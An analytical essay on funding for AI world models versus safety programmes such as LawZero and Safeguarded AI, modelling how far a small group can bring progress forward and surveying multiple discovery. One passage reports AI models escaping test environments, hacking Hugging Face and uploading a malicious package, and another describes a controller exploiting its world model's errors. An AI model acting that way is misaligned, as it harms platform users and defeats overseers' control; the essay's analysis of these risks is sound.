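Nvidia trained its first Cosmos world models, released in January 2025, on about 20 million hours of video. The licence lets anyone download the models and use them commercially. In *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026), Ming-Yu Liu, a vice president at Nvidia's Cosmos Lab, describes world models as a "generative training facility". Nvidia also sells robot-simulation tools and small onboard computers for running AI, according to *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* (Shao, 2026). It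 can profit from Cosmos without charging for it by selling these products and the many chips that customers need to train robots in simulation.

### Predicting without drawing the picture

Genie 4 and Atlas have to produce images, which hold a great deal of detail. Atlas can generate a minute of video at 1440p. With 2,560 × 1,440 pixels, three colour values per pixel and 24 frames a second, that minute contains about 16 billion numbers. In a video of the cup, nearly all of them would record details such as wood grain and reflections, which don't affect whether the cup falls.

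Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, takes the other route and predicts in a latent space. An encoder E turns each frame x into a shorter list of numbers, z = E(x), and a predictor F takes this list and an action a. Training tries to make

F(zₜ, aₜ) ≈ E(xₜ₊₁),

so the system predicts the code of the next frame and never has to draw the frame. The encoder can leave out the wood grain. It could also cheat by giving every frame the same code, which would make prediction perfect and useless. To prevent this, Meta trained the encoder against a slowly updated copy of itself, using more than a million hours of video with parts hidden.

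Meta then kept the encoder fixed and trained the predictor F on less than 62 hours of robot footage. An engineer supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner tries many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted code comes closest to the picture's code. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Robot arms using this method picked up and moved objects in laboratories that the training footage didn't include.

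The two approaches overlap. Many video generators also compute with compressed codes and turn them into pictures at the end, but their codes must keep enough detail to redraw the frame. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from 2025, works this way and is also used to train agents. Its developers trained it on recorded games of Minecraft, then trained an agent entirely inside its predictions. The agent then found diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without having practised there.

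Each approach has a drawback as a guardrail. A person can look at generated frames and see the cup fall, but generating them for thousands of plans takes a lot of time and compute. Latent prediction takes less compute, but somebody has to train another component to tell from the code whether the cup broke, and that component can be wrong. The encoder might also have left out a hairline crack in the cup because cracks seldom help it predict anything. LawZero wants probabilities for arbitrary statements in words, which none of these systems gives.

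Yann LeCun, who argued for latent prediction for years at Meta, now runs Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. Investors put a billion dollars into the company when it was less than three months old, so they were paying for a research programme and the people to carry it out.

### Who pays for industry's world models

AMI announced that investment on 10 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, not counting the new money. World Labs had also raised roughly $1 billion by May, according to Goldman. In June, Odyssey, which trains models on video to predict how scenes will develop, raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to Dotson's *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (2026).

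Bigger companies then started buying startups. On 28 September the chipmaker AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion in its own shares for World Labs (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li's physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*, 2026). AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed the purchase (EconoTimes, *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*, 2026). The World Labs team will keep working on its models and advise AMD's engineers on future chips (Evertiq, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*, 2026).

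A week after that, Amazon announced a deal, reportedly worth $7.5 billion, with Decart, an Israeli startup known for world models that respond to the user in real time. The price should not be added to the total for world models, because the deal leaves out Decart's models, including Oasis 3, which generates training data for robots (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*). Amazon wants the staff and the software they wrote to make AI models run more cheaply on its chips. The deal still needs regulatory clearance (Dina, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart's AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*), and the payment is in shares and depends on meeting targets over five years (Globes, 2026, *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition*).

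Companies that make chips took part in nearly all of these deals. Nvidia invested in AMI and in Reactor, a startup that has raised $74 million and sells software and computing capacity for running other companies' world models. Amazon invested in Odyssey, which agreed to use Amazon's chips. AMD invested in World Labs in two rounds before buying it, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*. These investors gain if world models use a lot of computing, and some of the money they invest will return to the chip industry as sales.

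### What the safety side has

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI a budget of £59 million. That is about $77 million at $1.30 to the pound, the rate assumed for the sums below.

LawZero launched in June 2025 with probably about 30 million US dollars. Some reports give roughly that figure, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from a Canadian outlet, says $40 million without specifying which dollars. It probably means Canadian dollars, since 40 million of them were worth about 29 million US dollars at the time. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and put its total at "over $35M USD", so it probably hadn't already raised 40 million US dollars by June.

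In July 2026, LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of the Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). LawZero gave no value for the donation, which isn't included in its cash total. So Nvidia is building world models, investing in other companies that build them, and supporting the best-known safety alternative. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

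| Recipient | Date | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | Investment |
| World Labs | by May 2026 | about $1 billion | Investment, in total |
| Odyssey | June 2026 | $310 million | Investment in one round |
| World Labs | November 2026 | $8.2 billion | Price paid by AMD, in shares |
| Decart | November 2026 | about $7.5 billion | Reported price for staff and software, without the world models |
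| Safeguarded AI | whole programme | £59 million (about $77 million) | Public budget |
| LawZero | by August 2025 | over $35 million | Donations, in total |
| LawZero | July 2026 | not stated | Computing donated by Nvidia |

### A ratio between 8 and 600

The two safety programmes have about $112 million between them. AMI, World Labs and Odyssey raised about $2.34 billion, which is 21 times as much. This is the fairest comparison the public figures allow, because both totals are money that organisations received and can spend.

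Other choices give very different answers:

| Industry figure | Compared with both safety programmes | Compared with LawZero alone |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised by AMI, World Labs and Odyssey ($2.34 billion) | 21 | 67 |
| AMD's price for World Labs ($8.2 billion) | 73 | 234 |
| Value of AMI, World Labs and Odyssey ($14.2 billion) | 127 | 405 |
| The same, plus the Decart deal ($21.7 billion) | 194 | 619 |

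The $14.2 billion includes AMI at $4.53 billion, its valuation plus the money it had just raised. Amazon isn't buying Decart's world models, so the last row only shows how high a careless count can go.

The ratio could also fall. If the government money that Bengio expects brought LawZero's funding to $200 million and the startups raised nothing more, $2.34 billion would be about 8 times the two safety programmes' combined funding.

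Claims that industry spends hundreds of times more on world models than safety researchers do are therefore probably based on valuations. AMD's $8.2 billion went to World Labs' shareholders. The price reflects what AMD thought the company was worth, including its help with designing chips, and AMD could pay it without spending anything more on research.

Even at startups, some of the money raised goes to running finished models rather than to research. Odyssey's chief executive has said that each user who accesses its Odyssey 2 model through the API needs a whole Nvidia H200 chip, which Goldman says costs up to $40,000. The chips to serve a thousand users at once could therefore cost $40 million, more than the total funding LawZero announced in August 2025.

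The figures also cover different lengths of time. If the startups spent their $2.34 billion in two years and the safety programmes spent their $112 million in four, industry would be spending 42 times as much per year, twice the ratio of the totals. None of the organisations has published a schedule that would show the actual annual ratio.

### The budgets nobody publishes

Google, Nvidia and Meta don't publish what they spend on individual research projects, so these ratios exclude spending on Genie 4, Cosmos and V-JEPA 2. Including it would raise industry's share, perhaps by a lot, because training a model on millions of hours of video is expensive. These companies also own much of the hardware that the startups have to rent.

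The comparison also leaves out some safety research. Richens and Everitt proved their theorems about agents and causal models at Google DeepMind, so their salaries are in Google's budget even though the work bears on safety. University research is missing from both sides. But Safeguarded AI funds proof tools and applications as well as world models, so counting its whole budget overstates safety spending on world models.

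Most of the industrial money goes to things safety researchers aren't trying to build. A sharper picture or more natural sound makes Genie 4 a better product but hardly helps anyone estimate the chance that an agent's plan will hurt somebody. Whether industry's work could replace safety research therefore depends on how much industry spends on the parts that a guardrail also needs, such as accurate probabilities for rare accidents.

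The safety programmes' $112 million is about 5% of the $2.34 billion that the startups raised. If the startups spend less than 5% of their money on problems that a guardrail also has to solve, the safety programmes are spending more on those problems than the startups are. If the startups spend a quarter of their money on them, they outspend the safety programmes by a factor of about five. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share. Judging by the systems they have shown, the startups seem to put a fair amount of work into predicting the effects of actions, and much less into measuring how far those predictions can be trusted.

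All the ratios above leave out spending on language models, which may be the biggest omission for LawZero. The Scientist AI would use familiar networks and training techniques and answer questions in words, so a company like OpenAI or Anthropic could be closer to building it than World Labs is, even though neither counts as a world-model company in these figures. Language-model companies could also be closer to providing what Safeguarded AI hopes for, frontier AI that helps write formal models experts can audit. Language-model spending may therefore be the industrial spending most likely to make these two programmes replaceable.

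## By how many days could a small group bring progress forward?

To convert a budget ratio into a number of days, we need a model of how research effort turns into progress. Growth economists use one that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which a small group has very little influence over when progress happens. In a rival model, where progress depends on a few rare ideas, the same group can have much more influence.

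### Progress as accumulated effort

Jones's equation is

dA/dt = A^φ L^λ.

Here A is the state of the art, L is research effort and dA/dt is the speed of progress. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is negative if the easy discoveries are gone, and positive if each discovery helps with the next. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that research differs from manufacturing because two teams that write the same paper have produced little more than one team would.

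Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up from today's level A₀ to some milestone A₁ gives

∫ L^λ dt = ∫ A^(−φ) dA = K.

The integral over A depends only on the two levels, so K is fixed. Reaching the milestone therefore takes a fixed total of L^λ, and an extra group can only help the field reach that total sooner. If we assume the milestone is T years away, we don't need to know φ, because T already determines K.

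Suppose everyone else's effort is 1 today and grows at rate g, so that it is e^(gt) after t years. Without the extra group, the field reaches the milestone at T, which means

K = (e^(λgT) − 1) / (λg).

Now a group adds a constant share f to everyone else's effort. This multiplies L^λ by (1 + f)^λ, or about 1 + λf when f is small. By year T the field has done λfK more than it needed. At that point it is adding e^(λgT) a year, so it must have reached the milestone earlier by about

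λfK / e^(λgT) = (f/g)(1 − e^(−λgT)).

The second bracket is always below 1, so the time shift never exceeds f/g. For example, if a field's effort grows by 1% a week, a group that adds 1% gives the field the effort it would have had a week later. The group therefore can't put the field more than a week ahead of schedule, however long it keeps working.

### Half a day, five days or a month

With illustrative values of g = 0.5 (effort grows by 65% a year), λ = 0.5 and T = 5, K is about 9.96, and by the end of the fifth year it is growing by 3.49 a year. A group with a 1% share of the effort adds about 0.05 to K, which the rest of the field would add in about five days at that rate.

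| Group's share f | Time shift | Cap (f/g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | half a day | 0.7 days |
| 1% | 5 days | 7 days |
| 5% | 26 days | 37 days |

Which row applies depends on the field. Compared with the three world-model startups, LawZero and Safeguarded AI belong in the bottom row, but those startups are a small part of the effort going into capable AI agents. The leading AI companies together probably spend at least $28 billion a year on research. If the two programmes spread their $112 million over four years, they would spend $28 million a year, or 0.1% of $28 billion. The top row is therefore the better guide for a milestone such as a dangerous general-purpose agent.

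Even these figures overstate the group's effect, because they assume it keeps a constant share of the field, which requires it to grow by 65% a year too. If a group starts at 1% of the field and stays the same size while the field grows, its time shift falls from 5 days to about 1.5 days.

### What λ and g might really be

Published estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the results of many studies and found an average of around 0.2, which implies a lot of duplicated work. With λ = 0.2, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 15%.

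Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure λ for software. Their best case was the chess program Stockfish, for which they had daily counts of the tests that developers ran and 255 measurements of the program's efficiency. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. For productivity in the whole US economy they got 1.33, with a standard error so large that they couldn't rule out zero. Research effort and productivity both grew steadily for decades, so they couldn't separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They estimated that 67 years of US data hold about as much information on λ as three independent observations would.

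*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies Jones's equation to AI and gives a value for g. It cites estimates that staff at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. It settles on research effort tripling each year, which makes g about 1.1. That figure is for frontier AI companies, and effort on world models may be growing faster or slower.

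For a group with a 1% share and a milestone five years away, the formula gives these time shifts in days:

| | g = 0.5 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| λ = 1 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

So the uncertainty about λ and g hardly changes the estimate. Across a range that covers most published values, a small group could bring progress forward by two days to a week.

### If progress waits for rare ideas

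Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 because its developers had started using a small neural network to judge positions. Jones's equation can't produce such a jump, so Erdil and colleagues had to add random jumps to the equation to fit the data.

If jumps like that account for most progress, the calculation changes. A group matters only if it finds a key idea that others would have found later, so

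expected time shift = p × D,

where p is the chance that the group finds the idea first and D is its lead over the next finder. A 2% chance of a two-year lead gives 0.04 years, or about 15 days. This is an average of very different outcomes. In 98 cases out of 100 the group changes nothing, and in the other two it brings the milestone forward by two years. In the effort model, the same group would bring it forward by a few days almost for certain.

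The formula assumes that the lack of this idea is delaying the milestone and that whoever is building towards the milestone will use the idea. The second assumption is more likely to hold if the idea is easy to copy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that when innovations are easy to replicate, other companies soon catch up with the one that made a breakthrough. A small group's idea could therefore have its full effect even if the group never reaches the milestone. Fast copying doesn't shorten D, because D measures how long others would have taken without anything to copy.

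Small groups don't necessarily matter just because ideas are rare. Suppose the rest of the field would take two years on average to find the idea, and the group's chance of finding it is proportional to its share of effort. A group with a 1% share then brings the idea forward by about 7 days on average, close to the effort model's 5. The rare-idea model gives a much larger answer only when p, the group's chance of finding the idea, is far above its share of effort. For a group with a 0.1% share to have a 2% chance, it would have to be about twenty times as likely as the rest of the field to find the idea per dollar spent. That could happen if it is searching somewhere the companies have no reason to look, but it is much less likely if the group is working on the same problems with less money.

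This is why the choice of model matters more than the inputs. For the group with a 0.1% share, switching from the effort model to a 2% chance of a two-year lead raises the answer from half a day to 15 days. A 10% chance of a five-year lead would raise it to six months. No plausible λ or g brings the effort model close to six months, because the shift can't exceed f/g. The evidence we need also depends on the model. Better spending figures would improve the effort model's estimate but would help little with the rare-idea model, for which we need to know how long a second team usually takes to find the same thing. The next section addresses that question.

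### The computing bottleneck

Both models so far treat research as if it required only thinking. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the value of an idea depends largely on computing power.

An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced one improvement at a time in small language models and measured how much more computing each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together, they made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

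Two changes differed from the others because their benefit grew with the amount of computing used. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text in sequence, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the gain is 352-fold. The other change was a correction to how developers split computing between larger networks and more training data, which added a further 3.7-fold gain. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain.

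The 88% is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters, and it leaves out everything since 2023, including recent advances in reinforcement learning. Still, it is evidence for the rare-idea model, though it doesn't show that a small group could have supplied the ideas. Google researchers published the Transformer, and DeepMind published the correction. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that an idea of this kind may look unimpressive at small scale, so a group with few chips could test the key idea, see a slight improvement and drop it. That lowers p, unless the group publishes the idea anyway and somebody with more chips tries it.

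In the LessWrong discussion *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, one commenter took the finding to mean that progress from software alone would be slow. Another replied that if two changes produced nearly all the progress, nobody knows what a third would do. Two changes are too few to settle the question.

If computing is the main constraint on progress, f in the effort model should be the group's share of the field's chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace computing with researchers' labour. In its baseline model the two are good substitutes, but in an alternative model, which assumes that useful experiments have to keep pace with the size of the largest systems, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced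 AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. LawZero's share of the chips is probably smaller than its share of the money, although nobody can calculate the chip share while the size of Nvidia's donation is unknown.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The obvious way to account for this is to raise g. If total effort grew tenfold a year, a group with a 1% share could bring a milestone forward by at most 1.6 days.

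That adjustment treats the AI workforce as arriving on a fixed schedule, when in fact it depends on A. Better algorithms make better AI researchers, so an early gain could compound. To include this, suppose AI systems multiply human effort by A^a. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(φ + aλ) L^λ,

which has the same form with a larger exponent on A. That exponent cancelled out of the time shift once T was fixed, and it cancels here as well. So g should count only the growth in people and chips that would happen anyway. Even if that growth stopped completely, the time shift would only rise to λfT, which is 9 days for the group with a 1% share. Compounding has already shortened T for everyone, and it doesn't give the small group any extra advantage.

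This holds even if AI progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it speeds up without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it hasn't yet. For that to happen, each one-point rise on their capability scale would have to make AI research 15% more productive, and they estimate that it adds roughly 9%. However, the algebra assumes that the small group has AI systems as good as everyone else's. If companies keep their best models for internal use, the group's share shrinks just when research is moving fastest.

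Trammell adds that a field can use only so many researchers at once, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Once a field has more AI researchers than it can use, a few more of any kind add nothing, and whatever raises the limit becomes valuable. One of his examples is an accurate simulator of a factory's production line, which would let engineers test many changes in parallel. Such a simulator is a world model, and a safety group that built a much better one could speed up everyone else's work by more than its own share of the effort. The effort model can't represent this, but the rare-idea model can if the simulator is treated as the idea.

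### Compared with a six-week delay at Anthropic

It's hard to know whether five days is a lot, but a recent delay at Anthropic gives some sense of scale. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

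The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the median estimate was 2 to 3 days, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The estimate is compatible with Amodei's judgement, which was about the company's position in a race rather than when dangerous capabilities arrive.

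In the effort model with the illustrative inputs, a group with a share of about half a percent brings a milestone forward by 2 to 3 days. The forecasters used a different and more detailed model, so the results can be compared only by order of magnitude. Still, if a few days are negligible when a safety group causes them, then Anthropic's delay is negligible too.

The forecasters expected a larger effect from Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. They estimated that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The two-week delay is about as long as the 15 days expected from a 2% chance of a two-year lead.

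### Does the danger depend on world models at all?

All these numbers are based on the assumption that the milestone depends on better world models, which may not be true for some dangers. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions AI models that broke out of their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and a Claude model that uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. These language-model agents may well have learned some model of their surroundings, as the theorems on general agents suggest, but nobody had to build them a separate simulator.

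If the dangerous capability will arrive through language models regardless of progress on simulators, research on simulators brings it forward by zero days in either model. We can account for this possibility by multiplying each result by w, the probability that the milestone depends on progress on world models. There seems to be no published estimate of w. If w is 10%, the 5 days become half a day and the 15 days become a day and a half. For robots that act in unfamiliar places, w is surely higher, since their developers already train them in simulation. It is harder to choose w for LawZero's predictor because it would use the same networks as language models, so an advance in training it could carry over to them directly.

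The calculation also applies to milestones that people want to reach sooner, such as a guardrail reliable enough to use, where the group may account for a large share of the spending. If LawZero and Safeguarded AI together match what everyone else spends on the problems that a guardrail has to solve, f is 1 instead of 0.001. The approximation fails when f is that large, but with the same illustrative inputs, the exact solution is a gain of about eleven months. If language-model companies turn out to be working on the same problems and the two programmes add only 10% to what others spend, the gain falls to seven weeks.

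## Would the same ideas have been found anyway?

Researchers have asked for more than a century whether somebody else would have made a given discovery. They usually look for results that two or more people found independently, called multiple discoveries. Estimates of how common these are range from one in several thousand to more than half, mostly because researchers count different things.

### Lists of simultaneous inventions

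In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples, in which at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. "Given the railroad and electric motors," Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

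Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further. In 1961, after collecting more than 260 cases, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, the discoveries that need a special explanation are those that only one person made. One of his arguments was that other scientists later made many of the discoveries that Henry Cavendish had left unpublished.

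These lists show that several people can make the same discovery independently, but not how often this happens, because nobody listed the discoveries that only one person made. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics also attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea. They list five inventors of the steamboat, including James Rumsey and Robert Fulton. Rumsey's boat pumped a jet of water out of the stern, while Fulton's turned paddle wheels. These count as the same invention if we define it as a boat driven by steam, but not if the definition includes how the boat moved.

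The lists also leave out failures. Merton (1963) conceded in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. So we don't know how many researchers have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. He also thought it would take a considerable number of ordinary scientists to make all the discoveries of one genius.

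*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* partly avoids this problem by starting from about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and checking each for independent efforts. It found at least one in 105 cases (55%), and in 72 cases (38%) somebody else succeeded or came close. The larger count includes people who only described a workable mechanism. For instance, Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, about two decades before Bell Labs had a working one, but he almost certainly couldn't have built it with the materials of the time. His patent is evidence that others would have thought of the transistor, but it is little help in estimating when they would have made one.

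### Most ideas have no backup

Major inventions are the most likely to attract rivals. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that also cover ordinary work. In a 1966 survey of academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, this would happen to about 2.5% of projects by the time they were finished. Only about 0.02% of American patents led to an official dispute over who invented something first. Clancy thinks 2–3% is plausible for academic papers.

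Suppose a project takes a year and has a 2.5% chance of being scooped in that year. If the researcher drops it and the annual chance stays the same, the probability that nobody has done the work after 20 years is 0.975²⁰, or 60%. Clancy also considers a 10% annual chance for an important idea, which would lower that probability to 12%. The chance that someone has done the work reaches 50% after about 27 years in the first case and under 7 in the second.

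Both waits would probably be shorter in AI, because more and more people and machines are looking for ideas. If the annual chance of discovery starts at 2.5% and rises in proportion to research effort, the 27-year wait shrinks to about three years when effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for the frontier companies. With the slower growth used in the earlier calculations (65% a year), it shrinks to a little over five. This assumes that some of the new effort goes to the neglected idea. If it all goes to popular projects, the idea can stay neglected for much longer.

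Clancy suspects that the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance is clear only in hindsight, since few people look for them. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* expresses less concern, because its list includes some inventions of this kind and the overall rate of multiple invention is still high, but it treats this as weak evidence.

The Cold War was a rough test of what happens when two groups of researchers can't easily read each other's work. Clancy recounts that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he finally asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians were numerous and well funded, but they had put much less work into some fields that Soviet mathematicians had developed.

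### When the runner-up is four months behind

The best measurements of a time shift come from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Nearly all researchers in the field deposit their results in a shared archive, which keeps each structure hidden until publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) searched the archive for teams that had deposited the same or a very similar protein before a rival's version became public, so neither team could have copied the other. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

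In one race, a team in California and a team in Leiden deposited structures of the same protein complex a week apart. The Californians' structure came out first, and the Leiden team wrote that it was essentially identical to their own. On average, the losing structures appeared 0.36 years after the winning ones, so without the winning team, the field would have waited a little over four months longer.

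We shouldn't apply those four months to science in general. The archive releases every structure within a year of its deposit, and a losing project counts only if it deposited its structure before the winner's was released, so no gap in this sample can exceed a year. The other 95% of projects had no rival close enough to measure. Projects in races also received more citations, 26 in five years compared with 17 for the rest, which fits Clancy's view that important results have more backups.

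Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival beat them. The teams that carried on took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten after depositing. They tended to include more structures in their papers and to write more about what the protein does. Some also used the winner's structure to help solve their own. So the winner changed what its rivals produced, as well as when the first result appeared.

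According to Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom*, the most promising projects attract the most entrants. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races finished two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins, but that their work was significantly worse. A safety group that joins a crowded race might therefore gain very little time and encourage every group, including itself, to check its work less.

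### The same discovery in different hands

Bikard, who studies innovation, compares simultaneous discoveries much as other researchers compare human twins. If two teams had the same idea, differences in what happened to it afterwards probably come from their surroundings. Clancy explains that Bikard finds the pairs by looking for papers that other scientists repeatedly cite together for the same point, and that this method produced 10,927 pairs in biomedicine.

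Studying simultaneous discoveries can't tell us how long a field would have waited without the first team, but it can show whether it matters who makes a discovery. In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx compared simultaneous discoveries made in different places and found that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic discoveries made far from where companies in the field do their research. So if two laboratories published the same result in the same month, industry might use only one laboratory's work. Merton also argued that a second discovery isn't necessarily wasted, because scientists often fail to notice the first.

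*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to research areas after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active. It compares 3,076 small areas in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive. Relative to the comparison areas, papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the researchers who had not been collaborators had made up the loss.

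The newcomers worked on the field's central questions but drew on different literature. The increase came almost entirely from papers that cited no earlier work in the area. It was largest among the most influential papers, with the number in the top 1% by citations rising by about 38%. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of money or journals to keep people out.

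So without a particular leader, a field may produce about as much research as before, but of a different kind. The study doesn't track whether anyone made the discoveries that the dead scientists would have made. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. AI is organised differently, since a few companies own most of its computers.

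### World models before there were computers to run them

Several researchers independently developed the idea of training an agent with a learned model of its surroundings. In 1989 Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow at Stanford trained a neural network to predict the movements of a simulated truck and trailer. They then used that network to train a second one to back the truck up to a loading dock. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber in Munich described a more general system, in which both networks could remember earlier inputs. Richard Sutton published Dyna the same year.

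As with the steamboat, whether this was one idea or two depends on how you describe it. Nguyen, Widrow and Schmidhuber passed errors backwards through the model to work out how the controller should have acted. Sutton's agent used its model to generate imaginary steps and learned from them as if they had happened. In a maze example from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, an agent learning only from real steps takes about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route, while one that also learns from 50 imaginary steps after each real one takes about three.

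Computers in 1990 could handle a maze with 47 squares but not learning from video. Schmidhuber's rule of thumb is that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. By that rule, it became about 400,000 times cheaper between 1990 and 2018, so an hour of computing in 2018 would have taken about 45 years on a 1990 machine of the same price.

The field was also missing some ideas. LSTM networks, which gave models a longer memory, came only in 1997, and the variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into short codes, came only in 2013. The variational autoencoder is another multiple discovery. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted it in December 2013, and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted essentially the same method a month later.

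Several groups started work almost as soon as these methods and cheap graphics chips existed. Between February and July 2015, teams in Uppsala and London, in Freiburg, and in Michigan each published neural networks that learned from images to predict the effects of actions. This suggests that most of the 25-year wait was for computing power. The 2015 papers would probably have appeared at about the same time without the 1990 work, but it's hard to be sure because most researchers in the field learned from a textbook that included Dyna.

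The early work therefore had a lead of decades but may have brought usable world models forward by very little.

### The crowded years from 2018

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) made the term "world model" popular. Their system had one network to compress each image into a code, another to predict the next code, and a tiny controller to choose actions. They trained one controller entirely inside the model's imitation of the video game Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs.

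At first the controller exploited the model's mistakes, using movements that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, which made its mistakes harder to exploit, and the controller's average in the real game rose to 1,092.

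Ha and Schmidhuber had to deal with controllers that exploit their model's mistakes, because such controllers play badly. A guardrail faces the same problem, although Ha and Schmidhuber weren't trying to build one. Safety researchers therefore share at least part of their search for a more robust predictor with researchers who have other goals.

Progress after that was quick. In November 2018 Danijar Hafner and colleagues, including Ha, published PlaNet, which planned by trying out action sequences in a learned latent state. Dreamer followed in December 2019 and trained a controller by passing errors back through the predictions, as Nguyen, Widrow and Schmidhuber had done. Two weeks before Dreamer, DeepMind had posted MuZero, which matched the company's best program at Go and chess without being given the rules.

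In 2017, researchers in Michigan and at Google published one of MuZero's predecessors, a smaller system of the same general kind. But the Michigan group would have struggled to reproduce MuZero's results at a university, because DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's specialised chips for each board game just to generate practice games.

Dreamer and MuZero appeared at nearly the same time, but Dreamer is easier for an overseer to inspect. It learned to turn its latent state back into an image, so a person could see roughly what it predicted. MuZero learned to predict only rewards, promising moves and the likely final outcome, which is enough to play well but produces no image to inspect. If DeepMind had published nothing that autumn, agents that plan with learned models would still have appeared about when they did, but the most prominent example would have been easier to inspect.

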